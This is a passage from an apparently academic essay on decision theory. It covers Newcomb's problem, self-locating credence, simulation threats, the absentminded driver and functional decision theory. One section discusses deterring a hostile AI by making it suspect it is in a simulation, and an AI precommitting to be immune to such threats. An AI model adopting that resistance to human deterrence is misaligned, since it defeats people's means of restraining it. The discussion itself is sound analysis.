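Another participant compared pressing "sim" with erasing the evidence for global warming from everyone's minds. Erasing it would lower people's expectation of a catastrophe without making one less likely. Similarly, creating copies makes Nora less confident that she is the original, but doesn't make the original worse off. Pallas also notes that if the simulations ran a year later, an evidential theorist would press "not sim" partly because doing so would be good evidence about what year it was.

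Her decision is also unstable. Once Nora settles on "not sim", she can infer that she is the original, because copies exist only if the original presses "sim". But an original who knows this would do better to press "sim". Nora can stick to her decision only by treating a change of mind as bad news about whether she was the original all along. A committed evidential theorist can accept that, but it is less attractive than one-boxing, which leaves the original with a million dollars.

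Choosing a policy in advance doesn't settle which button Nora should press, because she would first have to decide whose payoff to count. If she thinks only the woman in the chair will be her, her policy should be to press "sim". If she thinks she is equally likely to end up as any of the 1,001 agents, as someone who cares about psychological continuity might, it should be to press "not sim". FDT leaves the same question open, since an agent who treats her choice as fixing what every run does must still ask "best outcome for whom?", as one participant put it.

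Some participants argued that the puzzle was incoherent because a utility function should rank complete histories of the world, so two physically identical agents can't have different utility functions. Others replied that a utility function could rank what Elga calls centered worlds, which also specify who the agent is. That reply seems right about ordinary selfishness. Rudolf Lingens, lost in the Stanford library, can want dinner for himself without knowing which of the people in the world he is.

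Selfish agents may still have a reason to change their goals. One participant imagined a man called D who wants to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine. If he first changes his goal from "I am king" to "D is king", his copy will help him instead of competing with him. But he might then find that he is the copy and has given up his own ambitions. Nora risks less by changing her goal before her scan in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's copy can't spend money anyway. If she can make herself want the money to go to the original, the copy will take one box and the original will find a million dollars. Armstrong similarly concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents who can redefine it will have a motive to do so.

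The puzzle is harder if the copies get 0.2 for "not sim" and 0.1 for "sim". An agent who expects to press "sim" is then probably a copy, so she should press "not sim". An agent who expects to press "not sim" is the original, so she should press "sim". A causal theorist who can randomise should press "sim" with the probability that makes her equally likely to be the original or a copy. That probability is 1 in 1,000 if she thirds, because at that rate there are as many copies as originals on average, and about 50% if she halves. The choice between halfing and thirding almost completely determines what she does here, though it rarely mattered in Newcomb's problem.

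### Threats made by simulating the target

Pallas's copies receive a mild reward. The Philosophy Defense Force instead threatens to torture Dr. Evil's duplicate, Dup, unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

This assumes that Dr. Evil is afraid for himself. If he cares only about destroying the Earth, he should ignore the threat. If he is Dup, he has no bomb and nothing he does will affect the Earth, and if he is Dr. Evil, surrendering will ruin his plans. The threat works only because he is selfish, whereas in Newcomb's problem a selfish copy had no reason to do what would benefit the original.

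*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces a similar idea to a 2007 message in which Rolf Nelson suggested deterring a hostile AI from harming people by convincing it that it might be in a simulation designed for that purpose. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he noted the resemblance to Dr. Evil and listed ways the plan could fail, such as that the AI might have goals about things "outside any simulation", or a basic aim of never letting rewards or punishments manipulate it. Participants in a later discussion gave the example of an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible, which has nothing to lose in a simulation because it can't make any there. They also gave the example of an AI that wants to finish a particular calculation, which it can do even in a simulation, so a simulator can threaten to stop it.

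One participant gave a numerical example of a threat. The target can comply or defy, and she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated.

| | Complies | Defies |
|---|---|---|
| If she is real | −10 | +50 |
| If she is simulated | +10 | −100 |

Complying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and defying is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, so she should comply. This result is less robust than the one in Newcomb's problem, because she should comply only if her credence in being simulated is at least 6/17, or about 35%. Someone who agrees with Weatherson that equal credence isn't required, and who adopts a range of credences from 0.2 to 0.8, gets no clear answer.

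Her choice also depends on how much she cares about what happens in the simulation. The participant was trying to make sense of another person's view that simulated events matter much less than real ones. If she multiplies the simulated payoffs by 0.001, complying is worth −4.995 and defying 24.95. With even credence, she should comply only if she counts simulated payoffs at 55% or more of their value. The person who held this view was willing, as a simulation, to accept some torture for the sake of the original, whose choice mattered. This isn't irrational, but it requires a simulation to care more about the original's success than about its own pain.

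Another reply is that the threatener runs the simulation to make the real target comply, so he would have no reason to simulate her if he knew her policy was to defy him. She could then be sure that she is real, and she would get 50 instead of −10.

The reply works only if the threatener learns her policy before he simulates her, and only if that policy influences what he does. If he has to run the simulation to find out how she responds, a copy already exists by the time he learns that she defies threats. He may decide not to create any more, but he can still punish that one. He may also have resolved to punish defiance even if doing so leaves him worse off, perhaps to impress other targets.

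Let q be the probability that he simulates and punishes her if her policy is to defy, and suppose that he would certainly simulate her if her policy were to comply. Complying is then worth 0, because the copy's 10 cancels the original's −10. If she adds up the payoffs of everyone who exists, defying is worth 50 − 100q, so it is better than complying when q is below 1/2. If she instead averages the payoffs in each possible world, defying is worth 50 − 75q and is better when q is below 2/3. If she cares only about the original, she should defy every threat of this kind. The case for never yielding therefore depends partly on how the threatener would respond and how much she cares about her copies.

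It also supports adopting a policy in advance. A causal theorist who has received the threat will reason that defying it now can't prevent a simulation that has already begun, and will comply. Dr. Evil is in an even worse position, because the Force never lies and has told him that Dup exists. A reputation for defiance might have discouraged the Force from creating Dup, but it is too late for that once he has read the message.

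One participant in the discussion of Nelson's idea suggested that an AI, before it first looked at the outside world, could make itself unable to understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then find that threats had no effect. Another replied that the threatener could resolve to punish the AI anyway, in which case this precaution would only get it punished. Each side therefore wants to commit first and to have the other side know it.

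Elga describes how Dr. Evil could commit himself to not surrendering without relying on strength of will. Before any message arrives, he could install hundreds of brains in vats on his moon base, each in the same subjective state as him, and arrange to have them tortured if they surrender. When he reads the Force's threat, he should think that he is probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender for fear of torture. The Force could respond by creating thousands of duplicates of its own, and Dr. Evil by creating millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on this kind of "brain race".

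## From one simulation to any kind of dependence

Neal's argument gives a causal theorist a reason to take one box from a predictor that simulates her. But many predictors don't simulate anyone, and some cases that divide decision theorists involve no predictor, only people who think alike. A series of formal results extends the argument towards these cases, but doesn't cover selfish copies or copies with edited goals.

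### The absentminded driver

The results began with a puzzle about forgetting in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't plan to do different things at the two exits.

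If he can't randomise, his best plan is to drive on every time and sleep at the motel. But when he reaches an exit while following this plan, he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving the highway is worth 2 on average, which is more than the motel is worth. He now wants to abandon the plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

He can do better by randomising. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

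To assess this plan on the road, he needs to judge how likely he is to be at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that he imagine repeating the trip night after night and ask what proportion of his arrivals at an exit are at the first one. In three typical trips, he reaches the first exit three times and the second twice, so his credence in being at the first should be 3/5. This follows generalised thirding, under which an agent's credence in being at a choice point is the expected number of visits to it divided by the expected number of visits to all choice points.

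Whether he keeps to the plan depends on what he thinks he is deciding. If he assumes that the probability he picks now will also apply at the other exit, he will want to drive on with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, since he calculates that this is worth 1.8 rather than 1.6. He might instead take his behaviour at the other exit as given and decide only about this one. Then, if he is at the first exit, leaving gets him 0 and driving on gets him 2 on average (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1). If he is at the second, leaving gets him 4 and driving on gets him 1. With credence 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second, both options are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

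A halfer wouldn't value driving on and leaving equally. The plan brings the driver to only one exit a third of the time and to two otherwise, so halfing gives him a credence of 2/3 in being at the first (1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3). Driving on is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he abandons the plan.

### Why the best policy gives no causal reason to leave it

An exact simulation puts Nora in much the same position as the driver. A single policy operates in both the simulated room and the real one, and she can't tell which room she is in.

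Suppose an agent expects to follow some policy. She uses thirding to assign probabilities to where she might be, takes what the policy does everywhere else as given, and asks which action here would have the best causal consequences on average. Her policy is a CDT policy if every action it might select is among the best, so that she has no causal reason to deviate. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every ex ante optimal policy is a CDT policy, as long as all the dependence between choices comes from exact copies or from repeated choices by one forgetful agent.

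The proof compares a small change in the whole policy with a change in one choice. Suppose the agent raises the probability of some action by a small amount ε at every choice point. This usually changes none of her choices and occasionally changes one. The probability that it changes two or more is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. Her expected payoff therefore changes by ε times a sum over the choice points, where each point contributes its expected number of visits times the causal gain from taking the action there. Dividing the sum by the expected total number of visits gives the gain that a causal theorist who thirds would calculate. If that gain were positive, a small change would improve the policy, so the policy wouldn't have been optimal.

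The driver's payoff of 4p − 3p² rises at a rate of 4 − 6p as p increases, and he can expect to reach 1 + p exits. The causal gain from driving on rather than leaving should therefore be (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Calculating the gain directly from his credences gives the same formula, which equals zero at p = 2/3.

Jessica Taylor reached the same result in 2016 for agents who choose based only on their current observation. This setting includes Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described exactly which policies are CDT policies. As Cooper and colleagues restate their theorem, a policy is a CDT policy if and only if its expected payoff doesn't begin to rise as the agent shifts towards any available action.

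That is a weaker condition than being the best policy. Suppose we change the driver's payoffs to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the road. He should drive on every time. But if he expects to leave at every exit, he can be certain he is at the first one. Driving on would take him to the second, where he would leave and get 0. He therefore has no causal reason to change, and gets 1 instead of 2.

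Piccione and Rubinstein mention that the decision-maker in such problems can be interpreted as an organisation whose members have the same interests and act on common instructions. Such an organisation can get stuck in the same way, because no member gains by departing from the instructions alone. Neal's predictor with three unreliable simulations creates this trap too.

The theorem therefore guarantees that a causal theorist can keep to the best policy if she already expects to follow it, but not that she will come to expect to. She could list all the CDT policies and pick the one with the highest ex ante payoff, but she would then be choosing by ex ante payoff and using causal reasoning only to approve the choice. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and proves that every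 finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind. That result also leaves open which equilibrium the players will reach.

### A predictor that simulates half the time

The trap doesn't arise with a single simulation, because the value of changing one run doesn't depend on the other run. An example is Cooper and colleagues' 75% predictor, which simulates Nora only if its coin lands tails. Her credence that she is the simulation is 1/3 if she uses thirding and 1/4 if she uses halfing.

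With $400,000 in the transparent box, these credences lead a causal theorist to different choices, and only the thirder's choice agrees with the ex ante comparison.

| How Nora evaluates one-boxing | Calculation | Gain over two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | $750,000 − $650,000 | +$100,000 |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 | +$66,667 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 | −$50,000 |

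The thirder's figure is the ex ante figure divided by 1.5, the expected number of runs (one on heads, two on tails). The two figures therefore always have the same sign, and both are zero when the transparent box holds $500,000. The halfer's figure is zero at $333,333. Between these amounts, a causal theorist who halves takes both boxes, and people who reason like her end up with less money on average.

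This looks like an argument for thirding. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, describes this as a natural way to approach the dispute: we turn Sleeping Beauty into a decision problem, work out what each belief would lead the agent to do, and ask whether that action is reasonable. But a belief leads to an action only when combined with a decision theory, so this method tests the belief and the decision theory together.

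An evidential theorist who halves also gets the right answer here. She gives tails a probability of 1/2 and treats her choice as evidence about both runs, so she values one-boxing at $750,000 and two-boxing at $650,000, the same as ex ante. If she thirds, she overestimates the benefit of one-boxing, because she counts the simulation once in her credence and again in her evidence. With $600,000 in the transparent box, she would value one-boxing at $833,333 and two-boxing at $766,667, although the ex ante values are $750,000 and $850,000. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) accordingly studies EDT with double halfing and CDT with thirding as alternatives to ex ante optimality. Good results can therefore support thirding only for someone who already accepts CDT.

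### Dorothea and her imagined simulations

In all these cases, the agent forgets or somebody copies her. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same method works when neither happens and the agent merely believes that something correlates with her choice. They call this thing a dependant, and it could be any kind of predictor or another person. They call the rule connecting its behaviour to her policy a dependence function.

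Their main example concerns Theodora, the prisoner who wakes twice without remembering the first time, and her twin Dorothea, who is deciding whether to testify against her. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she refuses to testify both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
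| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gets 2 more by testifying. But Dorothea knows her twin reasons very much as she does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora is more indecisive than Dorothea, so this probability rises only from 1/6 to 5/6 as p goes from 0 to 1.

We would get the same formula if Theodora, each time she woke, ran three simulations of Dorothea, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore reason as if this were happening, even though nobody in the story simulates anybody. Over the two wakings there would be six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, so thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 in being a simulation.

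She then works out what cooperating would cause. If she is the real Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates at that waking by 2/3 (from 1/6 to 5/6). Theodora's cooperation there gives the real Dorothea 3 if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, and nothing otherwise. If F is the probability that Theodora cooperates at any one waking, the overall gain from cooperating is 6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F − 2/7.

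The gain from cooperating is −2/7 both when Dorothea is certain she will testify (p = 0) and when she is certain she will cooperate (p = 1), so she has a reason to change only in the second case. The gain is zero at two values of p in between, where she is willing to randomise.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff ex ante | Is it a CDT policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
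| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes, although it is the worst policy of all |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes, and it is the best |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

An ordinary causal theorist would testify and expect 2.08. With the imagined simulations, Dorothea can also justify the policy worth 2.19, but the simulations don't rule out the other two policies. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is the less worrying one, because it is unstable. If Dorothea expects to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating becomes the better option, and if she expects to cooperate slightly less often, testifying becomes better. Always testifying is stable, so she could keep doing it indefinitely.

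### What simulations can reproduce

Dorothea's formula happened to have a form that simulated choices can produce. Suppose a dependant's behaviour depends on N simulated choices. The probability of each sequence of choices is a product of probabilities in the agent's policy. Given a sequence, the dependant takes each of its actions with some probability, which can't be negative. Adding up over the sequences therefore gives the probability of each action as a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse, that N simulated choices can produce any dependence given by such a polynomial of degree at most N.

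Not every polynomial qualifies. Suppose a predictor is certain to fill the opaque box if Nora decides by tossing a fair coin, and certain to leave it empty if she is sure to take both boxes or sure to take one. The probability of a full box could be 4p(1 − p), where p is her probability of one-boxing. No number of simulations could produce this. If Nora always takes both boxes, so does every simulation, so the predictor must leave the box empty whenever it sees that result. But there is a small chance of the same result when she tosses a coin, so the predictor can't be certain to fill the box then. When the agent has only two options, the only polynomials that fail to qualify are those that make the dependant's action certain under some policy that randomises, but not under every policy.

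In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20% of the time. If she means to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks this is also the probability that Theodora will cooperate on both occasions. Theodora's probability of cooperating at each waking is therefore the square root of 0.8p + 0.1, which isn't a polynomial. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1), so she does best if she always means to cooperate.

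Simulations can still approximate the square root. Theodora could run many simulations, count what share of them cooperate, and apply the formula to that share. If three out of four cooperated, she would act as if p were 0.75. The approximation improves with more simulations, and Cooper and colleagues show that this works for any continuous dependence function, meaning one without sudden jumps. The best policies in the approximate problems also approach the best policies in the real one. In the drugged version, with enough simulations, the only CDT policy is to cooperate for certain.

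This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because someone has to choose the approximations. Tiny ripples can be added to an approximation without moving it far from the true function, but each ripple may create points where the payoff is locally flat, and every such point is a CDT policy. With odd enough approximations, almost any policy could be the limit of a series of CDT policies. But CDT policies approach the optimal policies however one approximates the problem.

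Cooper and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't need a long series of approximations. Whether a policy is a CDT policy depends only on how the payoff responds to small changes in the policy, so the imagined simulations need to be accurate only near the policy the agent expects to follow. If she expected to follow a different policy, she could imagine different simulations. The method works exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite rate of change at every policy.

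Their most general proposal, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", uses no simulations. Dorothea considers that she might be Theodora, and assumes that if she is, choosing to cooperate only makes Theodora somewhat more likely to cooperate. Each dependant has a weight, which multiplies its expected number of visits when Dorothea calculates her credences, and a rule for translating her choice into its own behaviour. Together, the weight and the rule must reproduce how the dependant responds to small changes in her policy. If the dependence function is differentiable, every ex ante optimal policy is then a CDT policy, and the other CDT policies are the same as they would be with simulations.

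The methods can give Dorothea very different credences. The table shows some of these credences for the drugged version, assuming she is certain she will cooperate.

| How Dorothea models Theodora | Credence in being herself | Causal gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations at each waking | 1/2,001 | About 0.0004 |
| One simulation at each waking, accurate only near this policy | 1/3 | About 0.27 |
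| Generalised generalised thirding, with weights of 2 for Theodora and 0.8 for herself | 1/6 | About 0.17 |

Dorothea's ex ante payoff rises with p at a rate of 0.8, and each gain is that rate divided by the number of runs or by their total weight. She therefore cooperates under every model, whether she is almost certain that she isn't the real Dorothea or thinks there is a one in three chance that she is.

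### Cases where no belief will do

The method fails when a dependant's behaviour changes abruptly. In Cooper and colleagues' counterexample, a predictor gives the agent a bottle of wine, which it poisoned the day before if it foresaw any chance, however small, that she would drink it. Drinking safe wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

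Suppose she expects to follow this policy. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe and she would gain by drinking it. If she is somehow the predictor's forecast, her choice determines whether the bottle is poisoned, but this makes no difference because the real agent won't drink. She therefore prefers to drink as long as she gives some credence to being the real agent. So the best policy isn't a CDT policy.

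To avoid this result, she would have to give some credence to facing a poisoned bottle, even though her own policy guarantees that she never will. Cooper and colleagues call a theory of self-locating belief "fanciful" if it allows this. They also show that fanciful theories don't help much. Suppose a dependant acts on the agent's probability rounded down, say to the nearest percent. For some problems of this kind, they argue, a theory that always endorsed the best policy would have to endorse every policy that involves randomising, so it would be no use to an agent who wanted to know how to randomise.

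The wine example depends on a predictor that can distinguish a policy of never drinking from one of drinking once in a billion times. No predictor could do this just by watching simulated choices. Suppose it runs a thousand simulations and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The best policy is then to drink about once in 202,000 times, and this is a CDT policy because the theorem for exact copies applies. The more simulations the predictor runs, the closer the best policy comes to never drinking. The causal theorist can therefore justify policies as close as she likes to the right answer in the original problem, but not the right answer itself.

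The results also assume that the agent and her dependants randomise independently, which is harder to set aside. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, it chooses a box at random. If the two runs toss separate coins, an agent who picks a box at random will find the $3 half the time and gain 50 cents on average. She should therefore pick at random, which is also the only CDT policy.

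Now suppose the coins in both runs always land the same way. Taking a box then always loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But if the agent expects to take neither, she also expects the predictor to have put $3 in a random box. Taking one looks like paying $1 for an even chance of $3, which is a good deal if she is real and makes no difference if she is simulated. She can't justify the best policy, even though nothing changes abruptly and the copy is exact. An artificial agent could easily be in this position, since programs often generate random numbers from a starting value that a predictor could copy along with everything else.

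### A belief, or a way of getting the right answer?

When a predictor runs simulations, a credence of 1/3 in being one of them is an ordinary self-locating belief, and the belief is true for one of the runs. Dorothea has a credence of 6/7, but she knows she isn't in one of Theodora's simulations, because Theodora doesn't run any. If her credence is a belief about simulations, she is very confident of something she knows to be false.

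Cooper and colleagues could reply that the simulations are only a model, and that Dorothea is really uncertain whether she is Theodora, who at least exists and thinks. But Dorothea can tell which sister she is, and they deliberately let her give credence to being someone who sees different things. They explain that without this freedom, CDT might fail to reach the optimal policy in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins whose shoes have different colours. So even after seeing her own shoes, Dorothea may still have to treat herself as possibly the sister wearing the other pair.

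Observations can still matter. When Nora's walls are white and the simulation's are green, the simulation gets no weight once she sees white, provided that what she would do on seeing white has no influence on what the simulation does on seeing green. An agent can tell who she is equally well from the shoes or the walls, but in the shoes case one twin's policy is still evidence about the other's. So the credence seems to measure how much a dependant's behaviour correlates with the agent's, not how likely she is to be that dependant.

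The table of Dorothea's credences supports the same conclusion. Her credence about who she is should not be 1/3 or 1/2,001 depending on which of several equally good models she uses. Even for an exact simulation, adding another imagined run whose choice the predictor ignores changes the agent's credences but not which policies are CDT policies.

Thirding may still be more than a trick for reproducing known answers. Cooper and colleagues require that an agent's self-locating beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so she can't adjust them until they recommend whatever she already wants to do. Thirding meets this requirement with the 75% predictor, where a single credence of 1/3 gives the right answer however much the transparent box holds. A trick wouldn't usually work for every set of payoffs at once. Cooper and colleagues also say they want beliefs that justify good policies, not only the policies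 themselves.

However, the weights come from the dependence function, which describes what the agent's policy is evidence for, whether or not the policy causes anything. Neal's predictor that sorts people into categories is right 77% of the time, so Nora can model it as one that simulates her with probability 0.54 and otherwise fills the box at random. Thirding then gives her a credence of about 35% in being the simulation, and one-boxing gains an expected $350,000. This answers the complaint that the method of prediction shouldn't matter so much, because the best choice is now the same for two equally accurate predictors. But there is still nobody running a copy of Nora, which was Neal's reason for taking both boxes.

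The same step is even less attractive in Neal's revised smoking case, where Susan's decision is evidence about whether she has the lesion. A dependant can be any part of the environment that varies with the agent's policy, so the lesion could be one. Susan would then refrain from smoking because she might be her own lesion. A causal theorist could count predictors as dependants and exclude lesions, but she would need a reason for the distinction, and the formal results don't provide one.

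An agent who accepts the algorithm view, on which her choice fixes both runs at once, doesn't need these credences. Neither does an evidential theorist, who can count the correlation directly. They are useful mainly to someone who wants to keep the form of causal reasoning and still get the evidential theorist's ex ante answer. A causal theorist like Lewis thinks that correlations of this kind shouldn't influence the choice at all, so being able to get that answer by pretending to be a simulation gives him no reason to do so.

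## Treating the decision-maker as an algorithm

A causal theorist who thinks she may be the simulation still counts two choices, one in the computer and one at the boxes, and thinks she makes only one of them. Many one-boxers would say there is only one choice, because the decision-maker is a computation that runs in both the original and the copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out this idea in 2010 as timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if determining the output of the computation she implements. Most of the later debate is about the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017).

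### Changing the output instead of the act

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both adding 6288 and 1048. They may have different parts, but if both work, both will show 7336. Neither causes the other to show it. They agree because they compute the same function, meaning a fixed rule for getting from an input to an output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems "subjunctively depends" on the function. Causal dependence is a special case of this. For example, if a scribe writes down what the Paris calculator shows, her note depends on the sum too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

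An agent's decision function takes her beliefs, goals and observations and gives an action. Nora's brain computes it when she sits down at the boxes, and the predictor computes it too if it has an accurate model of her. To decide, she uses a diagram of what depends on what. One variable in it is the output of her decision function, with one arrow leading to what she does and another to what the predictor forecasts. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she reasons as follows:

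1. She sets the output to "one box" and follows the arrows, leaving everything else as it was. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99, which is worth $990,000.
2. She sets the output to "both boxes" and does the same. The opaque box is now full with probability 0.01, which is worth $11,000 together with the transparent one.
3. She chooses the output with the higher value, so she takes one box.

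A causal theorist goes through nearly the same steps, but the variable she sets is her physical act, which has no arrow to the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difference in terms of types and tokens. The word "box" printed twice on a page is one type with two tokens. Under CDT, Nora considers changing one token, her own act, while under FDT she considers changing the type, which changes every token.

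An evidential theorist also arrives at $990,000 and $11,000, but she counts every correlation, which can lead her not to smoke in the smoking lesion case. Under FDT, Susan should smoke, because her lesion doesn't compute her decision function. Yudkowsky's 2010 argument for treating Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently concerns a causal theorist who can bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, because that would make the million more likely, but she wouldn't bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't make her healthier. This gives some basis for distinguishing predictors from lesions, which the formal results about thirding couldn't provide.

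Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking case is badly confused, partly because it requires that Susan not know what she wants, and they prefer a case about a letter. Nora hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who never makes mistakes sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay when she gets the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential theorist pays, because paying proves that she has no termites. Nora refuses under both CDT and FDT, because whether she has termites doesn't depend on her decision. People who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they don't have termites.

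### One choice that settles both runs

Suppose the predictor runs a single exact simulation of Nora. The table shows what she gains by one-boxing if her choice affects only one of the two runs, as under CDT, and if it determines both, as under FDT. In every row except the last, she thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation.

| Nora's situation | Gain under CDT | Gain under FDT |
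|---|---|---|
| She wants the original to have the money | $499,500 | $999,000 |
| She wants money only for herself | −$500 | $499,500 |
| She is certain that she is the original | −$1,000 | $999,000 |

Under FDT, even a selfish Nora has a reason to one-box, because if she is the original, the output she settles on is also the output that determined what went into her box. The last row includes someone who is certain that programs have no experiences, and therefore that she isn't a program. Neal's argument for one-boxing doesn't apply to her, but FDT still favours one-boxing, because a program can compute her decision function whether or not it is conscious.

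Functional decision theory (FDT) and causal decision theory agree about the rooms with green and white walls. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy covering every observation she might make, and in this case the best policy is the one a causal theorist follows.

CDT and FDT also disagree about a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death says he will come for the man the next day, so the man flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to meet him all along. Ben Levinstein and Soares named another defence of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, after this story. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000, and Death predicts perfectly in a deterministic world. Under FDT, the agent stays in Damascus because Death will be wherever she goes and staying saves $1,000. Under CDT, whichever city she expects to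 choose, she has a reason to choose the other.

Thinking that Death may be simulating her doesn't help the causal theorist. If she is the simulation, her choice determines where Death goes, and she wants to send Death to the city where the original isn't. If she is the original, she wants to be in the city where Death isn't. Either way she wants to choose the opposite of the other run, so her decision is as unstable as before. She would also refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that gave her an even chance of escaping, because whatever she expects Death to do, she calculates that one of the two cities already gives her at least that chance.

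### Two programs and two whiteboards

Perhaps the clearest case for the algorithm view is a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact twins, which involves no predictor. Two identical, selfish programs can each send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues from this case that CDT is wrong. He gives each program a whiteboard. If one program wants certain words to appear on the other's board, light-years away, it only has to write them on its own. If it were offered ten million dollars to make the boards differ, it would fail however hard it tried. A program that keeps the $1,000 because this pays better whatever its copy does is comparing four outcomes, only two of which can happen, since both programs will make the same choice.

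Carlsmith calls this a kind of control and compares it to the control people have over the future in a deterministic world. Suppose someone copies the program on Monday, and the program makes its choice on Friday. Its state on Monday already determines what it will choose, but many philosophers would say the choice is still up to the program. If so, what an untouched copy of its Monday state will do when someone runs it later also seems to be up to the program. The program can't change what the copy will do from one thing to another, but nobody can change the future in that sense either. Carlsmith finds this conclusion wild, and he is much more confident that CDT is wrong than he is about what should replace it.

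Yudkowsky and Soares think it is the causal theorist who imagines something impossible. They say that imagining a different act with the same decision function is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 when 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal, denies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that CDT involves this. When a causal theorist considers taking one box, she imagines that her decision function gives that output too, while the content of the box stays fixed. This is a good reply if the predictor is sometimes wrong, because then nothing she imagines is impossible. The twins are a harder case for CDT than Newcomb's usual predictor, because with two flawless copies she has to imagine that the same program gives two different outputs for the same input.

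Neal accepts the causal theorist's answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as he did for his two embezzlers. He compares the dilemma to his Toronto case, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. He says the same about voting in a large election.

But the comparison with Toronto seems much weaker for exact copies. In Toronto, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people with the same forecast who take one. Among exact copies with the same input, no program keeps the money while its twin sends some. So there are no defectors who do better than cooperators in the same position, and Neal's most persuasive argument for two-boxing, which relies on that comparison, doesn't apply. He could still say that a program causes itself to be $1,000 richer by keeping the money, but that won't persuade anyone who doubts that causal effects are all that matters.

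Schwarz would rather change what the copies want. In his version, the twins get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A causal theorist who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own should stay silent. Her silence cuts their total sentence from ten years to two if her twin is also silent, and doesn't change it if her twin confesses. Carlsmith's programs would need to care much less, because sending $1,000,000 at a cost of $1,000 is worthwhile for anyone who values a copy's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent. Caring about others may well explain how people cooperate, but it doesn't settle what a completely selfish program should do.

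### Which part of Nora is the algorithm?

Exact copies of people don't exist, and Soares doesn't think his theory needs them. In an exchange with Carlsmith, he distinguished two things that "you" could refer to. One is the whole person, with everything she has learned and seen. In this sense, Soares holds the radical view that exact copies are all "you" until their observations differ. He compares this to the situation of someone about to look at a quantum coin, on the assumption that both results will occur. Before she looks, it makes no sense to ask whether she is the person who will see heads or the person who will see tails. O'Leary's waking twice in the trunk makes this view of "I" hard to accept, but the rest of Soares's account doesn't depend on it.

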